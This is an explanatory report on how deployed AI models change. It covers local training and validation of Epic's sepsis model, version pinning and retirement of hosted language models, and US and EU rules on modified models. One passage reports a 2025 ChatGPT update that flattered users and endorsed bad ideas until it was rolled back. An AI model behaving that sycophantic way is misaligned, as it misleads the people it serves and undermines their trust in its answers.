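| Weights | The same at every hospital | Adjustable with the hospital's own past patients |

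*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, trained Epic's sepsis model locally. The process resembled hosted fine-tuning. Epic fixed the method, the inputs and the training settings, while hospital staff matched each input to their own records and then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.

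In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 customer organisations still on version 1 and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on version 2.

### Both versions on the same patients

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained version 2 on its own patients' data. Version 2 raised the alerts while version 1 ran silently. The researchers defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The table shows the results for version 2.

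| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis, at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It also kept an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2 therefore seems to have largely fixed the first version's dependence on what doctors had already noticed.

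The comparison favours version 2 in some ways. Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, the outcome used in the test, but trained version 1 to predict a different outcome. Alerts from version 2 may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

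Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. If those patients count as missed, as in the last row of the table, the model caught 42% of Michigan's cases at the chosen threshold instead of 60%. But few of the excluded patients would have benefited much from an alert, because they already had sepsis within an hour.

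Even after local training, the model did worse at Michigan and Oregon than elsewhere. Their data came only from large referral hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis often starts later in the stay. The nine-hospital study had found a similar pattern for version 1. More local examples may not help much if the recorded inputs cannot distinguish sepsis from other serious illness.

Local training also did not make thresholds transferable. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

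Staff would still have faced many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, one in every 21 to 35 alerts was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours left fewer alerts, but most of them were false.

### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues ran their locally trained model silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, so its alerts could not affect the outcomes. They compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis. SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's hospital quality measure, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The last three columns use a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

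| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients with sepsis | False alerts per true alert | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 8 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 14 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 16 | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often right under Sepsis-3. Sepsis is less than half as common under SEP-1 as under Sepsis-3, so even a model that ranks patients well raises more false alarms for each case it finds. A hospital that buys the model to improve its Medicare quality scores should therefore not rely on results for Sepsis-3.

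The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the very sick. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The best-balanced threshold for that group was 18 instead of 9, and it would have flagged 36% of them.

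Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC held up for predictions made before the first antibiotics or blood culture, but it fell to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate test. Some of the model's apparent performance may therefore still come from clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

### How much did local training add?

None of these results isolates the effect of local training. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had fine-tuned the model, and the researchers say they cannot comment on how it performs without fine-tuning. The two versions of the model differ in method, outcome and inputs, as well as in the use of local data. Dutta and colleagues also tested only a locally trained model.

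The best indirect evidence comes from Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran version 2, which had not been trained locally, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area.

| | Tufts, not locally trained | Mass General Brigham, locally trained | Four health systems, locally trained |
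|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for whole encounters | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches about 60% of cases | 14.5% | 20% | 13–26% |
| AUROC for separate predictions | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.75–0.85 |

The first two rows suggest that local training adds little or a moderate amount. The results for the model without local training fall within the range for the locally trained ones. They also match Epic's figures of 0.84 to 0.88 for the three health systems that supplied the original training data, so the model does not seem to have lost much performance when it moved to Tufts.

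The studies used different methods, which may explain part of the large benefit that the last row seems to show. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. The other two studies pooled predictions from different times. Pooling probably makes ranking easier, because both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues also used a simpler measure of organ dysfunction. They expect local training to improve the model at Tufts, but they did not test this.

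Epic now relies more on local training when it defends the model. In 2026, researchers at Northwell Health combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model has built-in local training to deal with differences between sites. Epic also cited the validation at four health systems.

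Epic is right that the average is weak evidence about version 2. But the validation Epic cites found large differences between sites after local training, and it did not include a model without local training for comparison. The average is relevant to the many organisations that still use version 1.

A model can also transfer well without local training. Duke Health developed the Sepsis Watch model for its own hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. However, this was an easier setting than a whole hospital. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well Epic's locally trained model predicted sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in Mass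 General Brigham's emergency departments but only 0.76 in intensive care.

### From better scores to better care

Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 helps patients. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study of Epic's model in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. That study identified patients by billing codes, so the improvement may partly reflect staff recording more of the mild cases once they were looking for sepsis.

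A model can be less accurate than advertised and still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a vendor's sepsis model for children at two emergency departments that had tailored it to their own work. When the model alerted a nurse, staff called a short team meeting about the child. The model performed worse than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner than before the alerts began. They also received their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although that difference could be due to chance.

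The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this could be due to chance. The study compared different periods, so other changes in care may have contributed. The alerts and the meetings also began together, so the benefit may have come as much from the meetings as from the model.

A hospital with version 2 could measure the value of local training directly by shadow running the general and locally trained models on the same encounters. If both models used the same definition of sepsis and had thresholds set to catch the same share of cases, the difference in false alarms would show what local training had gained. This comparison is best made before either model raises alerts, because alerts influence the data, a problem that Duke's developers also note in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine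 Clinical Care*.

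## What can a customer do when the vendor changes a hosted language model?

A hosted language model runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can alter it, replace it or switch it off. A customer's results can therefore get worse even though its own data have not changed. Customers rarely have the choice of staying with an old version. By contrast, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after Epic released the second.

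If the bank that uses a hosted model to sort complaints notices more errors, it first needs to find out whether the complaints or the model have changed. It can run a fixed set of old complaints through the model again. If the model sorts them differently, something has probably changed at the vendor's end. If it sorts them as before but does badly on recent ones, the complaints have changed, and the bank can look for data drift in the usual way.

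### Dated versions and moving aliases

The customer's software names a model in every request. It can name a dated version, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which refers to one fixed model. This is called pinning. It can also use a moving alias, which refers to whichever version the vendor currently offers under that name. Google Cloud, for example, has aliases that switch automatically to each new stable Gemini model.

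| What changes | Example | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind an alias | The alias switches to a newer model | Yes |
| The system around the model | New hidden instructions, safety filters or computer chips | No |
| The accepted settings | The vendor removes a setting that controls randomness | Only until the customer has to move to a newer model |
| Availability | The vendor retires the model | No |

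A model name without a date may still refer to one fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 is the same model as the dated version above and will retire with it. OpenAI lists gpt-5-mini for shutdown together with its dated version, but a customer in the forum thread *Clarification needed* was unsure whether the undated name would keep working. Vendors also retire moving aliases. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the removal of chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, after three months' notice.

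Pinning gives the bank something stable to test, but Soto Valero warns that "you cannot pin the computation behind it." The same request can produce different answers even when the vendor has changed nothing. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect how numbers are rounded. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to an open-weight model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. The bank should therefore run each old complaint several times before concluding that the vendor has changed something.

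### Evidence of changes

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score zero, however good it was at arithmetic. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, and code with these marks failed the test even if it was correct. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added an equal number of non-primes, the scores were 84% and 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

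A change in a model's behaviour can harm a customer as much as a loss of ability. The formatting marks alone would have broken software that directly ran the code GPT-4 wrote. But a customer could have avoided the change for a while by pinning the March version, since both versions had dated names.

Changes to consumer products can be more sudden. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Fortune (2026) recalls criticism of a version so agreeable that it was "borderline sycophantic". Within a few days, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions and then restored the previous version. OpenAI wrote that its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

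In 2025, pinning a dated version did not protect customers from faults in Anthropic's infrastructure. The company reported that September that three overlapping faults had made Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic had not intended to change the model, and its own tests had failed to detect the problems that users were reporting.

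Customers can check for changes to a hosted model themselves. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected several answers to each prompt from a hosted service and from a reference copy of the model. They tested whether the two sets of answers differed more than chance would explain. Answers from 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 differed detectably from those of the published weights.

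A customer of a closed model has no reference copy, but it can save a set of answers on the day it approves a version and compare later answers with them. The comparison requires no known outcomes, so it is easy to repeat every week, but it cannot show whether the answers have got worse.

### Notice before a model retires

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

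Customers who use a model through another company also depend on that company's schedule. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its Copilot programming assistant, two months before Anthropic announced the model's retirement. The cloud platform Heroku allowed 30 days between deprecating nine open-weight models and shutting them down.

| Service | Model | Notice or deprecation | Shutdown | Days |
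|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 32 |
| Heroku | Nine open-weight models | 15 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 30 |

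OpenAI appears to have given half the notice for GPT-4.1 that it promises for generally available models. GPT-4o has the same dates, and a customer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic has given the notice it promises but now seldom gives more. Its notices ranged from 62 to 189 days in 2025, but all five in 2026 were 60 to 62 days.

A reseller can also drop a model while the vendor still supports it, or keep it after the vendor has retired it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep available until at least July 2027. Heroku scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 for shutdown in October 2026, almost four months after Anthropic retired it on its own platforms. A customer therefore has to check the retirement dates for the service it calls.

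Even a pinned model is available only for a limited time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months, and Claude Opus 4.1 for exactly a year. An organisation that needs several months to approve a change could spend much of that time preparing for the next model.

### Moving to a new version

The bank needs a set of test cases ready before any notice arrives, because sixty days is too short to collect outcomes that take months. It also needs to know by then where it uses each model, since missing one use can stop a service altogether. Before Anthropic retired two models in June 2026, the automation company Make warned customers that any workflow still using them would fail. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check automatically.

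The bank should keep a private test set of complaints with known categories, including rare ones and some that earlier versions got wrong. The tests should also check the format of the answers, since a correct category in an unexpected format can break the software that reads it. The bank should store the cases, prompts and scoring rules on its own systems. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation service and its feature for storing reusable prompts, so customers who relied on them had to rebuild their tests elsewhere.

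**Running both versions.** While the old model still works, the bank should send every test case to both versions and compare the results with a paired test, which also identifies negative flips. OpenAI advises customers to compare response times and costs as well. The bank should use the existing prompt first, to see the effect of changing only the model. It should also save several of the old model's answers to each case, because nobody outside the vendor can produce more after the model is retired.

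The bank can revise its prompts, since instructions written to correct the old model's tendencies may be unnecessary or harmful with the new one. It can use half of its test cases to guide the revisions and keep the other half for the final comparison. Using the same cases for both would make the new version look better than it is.

The customer may also have to change some settings. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that try to change "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. A bank that used a low temperature to get consistent answers now has to rely on its prompt instead, and should test how much the answers vary.

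**The customer can rebuild a fine-tuned model.** When the vendor retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions. To replace one, the customer needs its training examples and a record of how it prepared them, and it has to train and test the new model from the beginning. That may not be possible with the same vendor. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4.1. A bank with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will have to try a newer model with better prompts and documents, or fine-tune a model elsewhere.

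During a staged release, the bank can switch back to the old version if the new one does badly. Once the old version is retired, the bank needs another fallback, either a model from another vendor or an open-weight model that it can run itself. It should test the fallback on the same cases and write prompts for it in advance. A host can also retire an open-weight model, as Heroku's customers found, but a customer with a copy of the weights can move the model to another host. OpenAI also says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

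### The US government's contract clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has a standard contract clause that provides time for testing. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking.

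*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the parts of a government contract clause that deal with changing models. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The clause doesn't guarantee this access, but it goes further than a retirement notice because it provides time to compare the two models.

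The government may also run its own automated benchmarks on the product as configured for its users. A test of the bare model could miss a fault in the surrounding filters or instructions. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), classed the benchmarks as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. It also did not require the government to show contractors the tests. These terms would make it harder for a vendor to tune its model to the tests.

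If a material change to a model already in use makes its outputs more biased, weakens its safeguards, or reduces its performance or truthfulness, the contractor has to notify the government. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the deadline as seven calendar days. Zava points out that the period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so harm may have begun before the notice arrives. A seven-day deadline would have helped little with the Anthropic faults, which took weeks to diagnose.

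If an update improves average accuracy but makes the model worse at one agency's most important task, the contractor might also never identify it as harmful. The agency would have to find that problem with its own tests.

The duty to provide a successor is weaker when a third party controls the retirement, as happens when a contractor builds its product on another company's model. The contractor must then pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. If the third party gives 60 days' notice, the agency gets about 53. With 30 days' notice, as at Heroku, it would get about 23, which is less than the clause's normal testing period for a major version.

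### Objections and changes between drafts

Contractors strongly opposed GSA's first draft of the rule, from March 2026. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. GSA published a narrower draft in June, but Palantir still asked it to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

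| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental use | Language models the government buys, including in document tools, but not those contractors use internally |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every service provider | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
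| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

Much of the dispute over the June draft was about companies that the contractor does not control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to identify which of the four roles each supplier played and pass on different terms for each role. According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), they would also have needed written confirmation from each supplier that it had met the requirements.

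This was especially awkward for open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with the companies that use them. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the terms for those developers unworkable and asked for a phased introduction. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts that principle. Will notes that contractors must still pass the rules on foreign control down to models released with only their weights, but need not do so for models whose code and training data are also public.

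The drafts also differed on what counts as a change. OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors* reports that the June version would have required notice of certain material changes to providers, hosting environments and security controls, as well as models. Such notices could reveal system-level changes that pinning doesn't cover. But vendors adjust their systems often, and an agency notified of every adjustment would have trouble spotting the important ones.

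The final clause is less demanding for contractors in most respects, but it gives the government a broader right to suspend a model. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but still thinks parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. It is too early to know whether that will happen, or whether agencies will use their testing rights.

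A private customer can ask for similar terms, though it has less bargaining power than the federal government. Zava suggests agreeing on when the testing period starts and how staff will access the new model while the old one is still running. A customer that buys through a reseller can also ask to see the original vendor's retirement notice. A customer that has paid for fine-tuning should check what happens to the fine-tuned model when the contract ends. GSA's clause requires contractors to delete fine-tuned weights unless the government directs otherwise in writing, so an agency that wants to keep them must tell the contractor in writing before the contract ends.

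## What does the law require when a deployed model is changed?

A contract can give a customer notice of a change and time to test it. For some products, legislation also determines who may change the model and whether the changed model needs a new assessment. US rules on medical devices already apply, and comparable rules for "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act take effect in 2027 and 2028. Under both, a vendor can avoid a new review of each change by planning changes in advance. Both are less clear about changes that a deployer makes itself.

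### Planned changes to US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and software can count as a device. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to send the FDA a new marketing submission. Retraining an AI model can easily be such a change, so a manufacturer that retrained every quarter might need four reviews a year.

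A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Congress added these plans to the law in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and the performance the changed device must reach |
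| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol limits the risks |

The FDA expects a plan to list a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. These can include retraining the model to improve accuracy or accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also has to state whether all customers will get the same update or each site will get its own version, so it could use a plan to offer hospitals models retrained on local data.

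An FDA webinar in January 2025 explained how to use an authorised plan, based on an earlier version of the guidance that had the same three parts. The manufacturer checks whether the plan describes the change, whether it has followed the protocol, and whether the new version performs as required. If all three are true, it can release the new version without a new submission and keep a record of its reasoning. If not, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually lead to a new submission because plans cover only changes that would otherwise have needed one.

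Since 2019, the FDA has used the example of an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings suggest instability. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more cases. Suppose the authorised version detects 90% of cases and raises eight false alarms a day (these figures are invented). The plan would require the retrained version to detect at least 90% of cases, with fewer than eight false alarms a day, when tested on patients whose data were not used in training.

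| Retrained version | Within the plan? | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 91%, five false alarms | Yes | Release it |
| Detects 86%, three false alarms | No, it misses too many cases | Keep the old version or retrain again |
| Detects 91%, five false alarms, but the test included training patients | No, the test broke the protocol | Repeat the test on new patients |
| Detects 91%, five false alarms, and also warns 15 minutes before instability begins | No, the plan does not mention early warning | Make a new submission |

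The early-warning example comes from the FDA. The retrained model may be better in every way, but predicting instability is a different use from detecting it, and the FDA has not reviewed the model for prediction.

A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. After a significant change outside the plan, the manufacturer needs a new submission and has to establish the plan again. Changes to the plan usually need review too.

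Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that each is equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan for future changes, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any of those changes. This prevents a gradual decline but does not protect later improvements, and the same is true of comparing every update of a model with its first version.

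Plans are optional, and manufacturers can still make a submission for each change. A hospital should therefore ask before buying whether a product has a plan and, if it does, request the list of planned changes.

### When a hospital changes the device itself

An authorised plan covers the manufacturer's changes but does not permit a hospital to make its own. US regulations define a "remanufacturer" as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and remanufacturers have many of a manufacturer's duties. The FDA has a precedent for applying such duties to hospitals, having treated those that reprocess single-use instruments as manufacturers since 2000.

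However, the regulations exempt licensed practitioners, including physicians, dentists and optometrists, from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover a group that retrains a model for nine hospitals.

Repairs carry less legal risk when they leave the device as the FDA authorised it. Such repairs include fixing a broken data feed, sending certain patients to staff, and choosing a threshold within the range the manufacturer's instructions allow. Fine-tuning the weights is much more likely to count as a significant change.

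Recalibration outside the product is harder to classify. Suppose hospital B, from the sepsis example, multiplies the device's odds by 2.25 before its own software raises alerts. The device still produces the scores the FDA reviewed, but nurses act on the adjusted ones.

Under a 2016 law, these rules do not apply to certain hospital software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves.

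### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", the Act's term for the vendor. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not fraud detection. The category also covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of hiring and credit systems do the assessment themselves, while medical devices often need an independent assessor.

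The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of a substantial modification. A change after release qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the changed system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this rule even if only the current deployer will use the system. A bank that retrains a purchased credit model is therefore not exempt just because it uses the model only in its own branches. However, CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests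 on aspects that a change doesn't affect.

Planned changes do not require a new conformity assessment because the first one has already examined them. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically, so a model that staff retrain every quarter may not qualify. This may not matter much, since the definition of "substantial modification" excludes any change that the provider planned.

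It is less clear how detailed the plan has to be. An assessor can check a plan that names the data source, the tests and the minimum results for each group, but not one that says only that the provider may retrain the model. CERRE argues that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also observes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because a broader one leaves fewer later changes to assess. With hiring and credit systems, the provider judges its own plan, so it has a motive and an opportunity to describe future changes loosely. In the US, by contrast, the FDA reviews every plan.

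It is also unclear how certain the effect on compliance must be. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128 mentions changes that "may affect" it. If a possible effect is enough, almost any unplanned retraining could qualify, since accuracy is one of the requirements. Even an improvement might count. CERRE suggests asking whether a change brings new or greater risks, or significantly affects performance, bias or robustness.

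### When a deployer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

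A company can change a model's purpose without changing the model itself. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The bank that sorts complaints with a hosted language model would likewise become the provider of a high-risk system if it started using the model to assess loan applicants.

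Other uses are harder to classify. CERRE describes human resources staff who rank candidates themselves but use the chat system to summarise CVs or compare qualifications. If that use were enough to make an employer a provider, the category would include a great many ordinary employers.

For a purchased high-risk system, the legal requirements after a change depend largely on the vendor's documents. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use, including its specific context and conditions, that the vendor describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A deployer should therefore read these documents before it uses a model on a new group of patients or applicants.

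The new provider needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. This may be beyond an organisation that bought a model because it could not build one. The original vendor ceases to be the provider of that specific system but still has to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spells out what it must supply:

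- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

A vendor that fails to cooperate can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. As worded, this exception does not seem to help a vendor whose system was already high-risk.

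The duty leaves trade secrets protected, and the list does not mention weights or training data. Article 25 may help a deployer document and test a modified model, but the deployer cannot rely on it to get the access needed for retraining.

### Five changes to a hiring tool

CERRE applies the rules to the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The project behind this analysis received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators interpret these rules.

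In the clearest case, the retailer starts using the system to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, and the retailer would then become the provider. Four smaller changes are harder to judge.

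| Change | Made by | Why it might be routine | Why it might be substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for all advertised jobs | Retailer | No new data or functions | The vendor assessed the system only for entry-level jobs |
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
| New score weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | The vendor supplied these settings | The vendor may not have assessed this combination |
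| A newer language model inside the product | Vendor | The vendor may have planned for it | Accuracy changes significantly |

Suppose the vendor's assessment allows yearly retraining as long as the rate at which the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants differs by no more than 3 percentage points between women and men. If the retrained system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, the change is within what the assessment allows. If the figures were 13% and 8%, the change would fall outside it and would probably be substantial. The retailer should therefore test the retrained version before replacing the old one.

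The definition does not specify who must carry out a planned change. A vendor could presumably include retraining by its customers, with fixed methods and limits, in the first assessment. This would suit products like Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own patients' data.

A vendor that lets customers adjust score weights and cut-offs has foreseen that they will do so, but it may have tested only part of the range. Suppose it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80, and a retailer chooses 40 to get a longer shortlist. The retailer can argue that the product allowed this, but a regulator can reply that nobody had assessed the result. A hospital that moves an alert threshold faces the same problem. It is safest to stay within the range in the vendor's instructions, or to get the vendor's written agreement to go beyond it.

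When the vendor replaces the underlying model, the retailer remains a deployer because it did not make the change itself. The vendor may need a new conformity assessment unless it planned for the swap. It would struggle to claim that replacing the model was just a case of the system continuing to learn.

If the developer of the underlying model gives only 60 days' notice before retiring it, a hiring vendor without a plan could struggle to choose and assess a successor in time. Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access, and the vendor could use such an agreement to ask for longer notice.

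Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from that requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This could cause the same problem with open-weight models that contractors raised about the US government's draft clause.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. This limit matters for a staged release of a substantially modified system, which could reach real applicants or patients before the new assessment is complete. Article 60 provides a regulated route for real-world testing, and the 2026 regulation extended it to products such as medical devices.

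### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has applied separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. The indicator for this, under guidelines announced in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

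If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding but indicate how regulators are likely to read the Act.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the line. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

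operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

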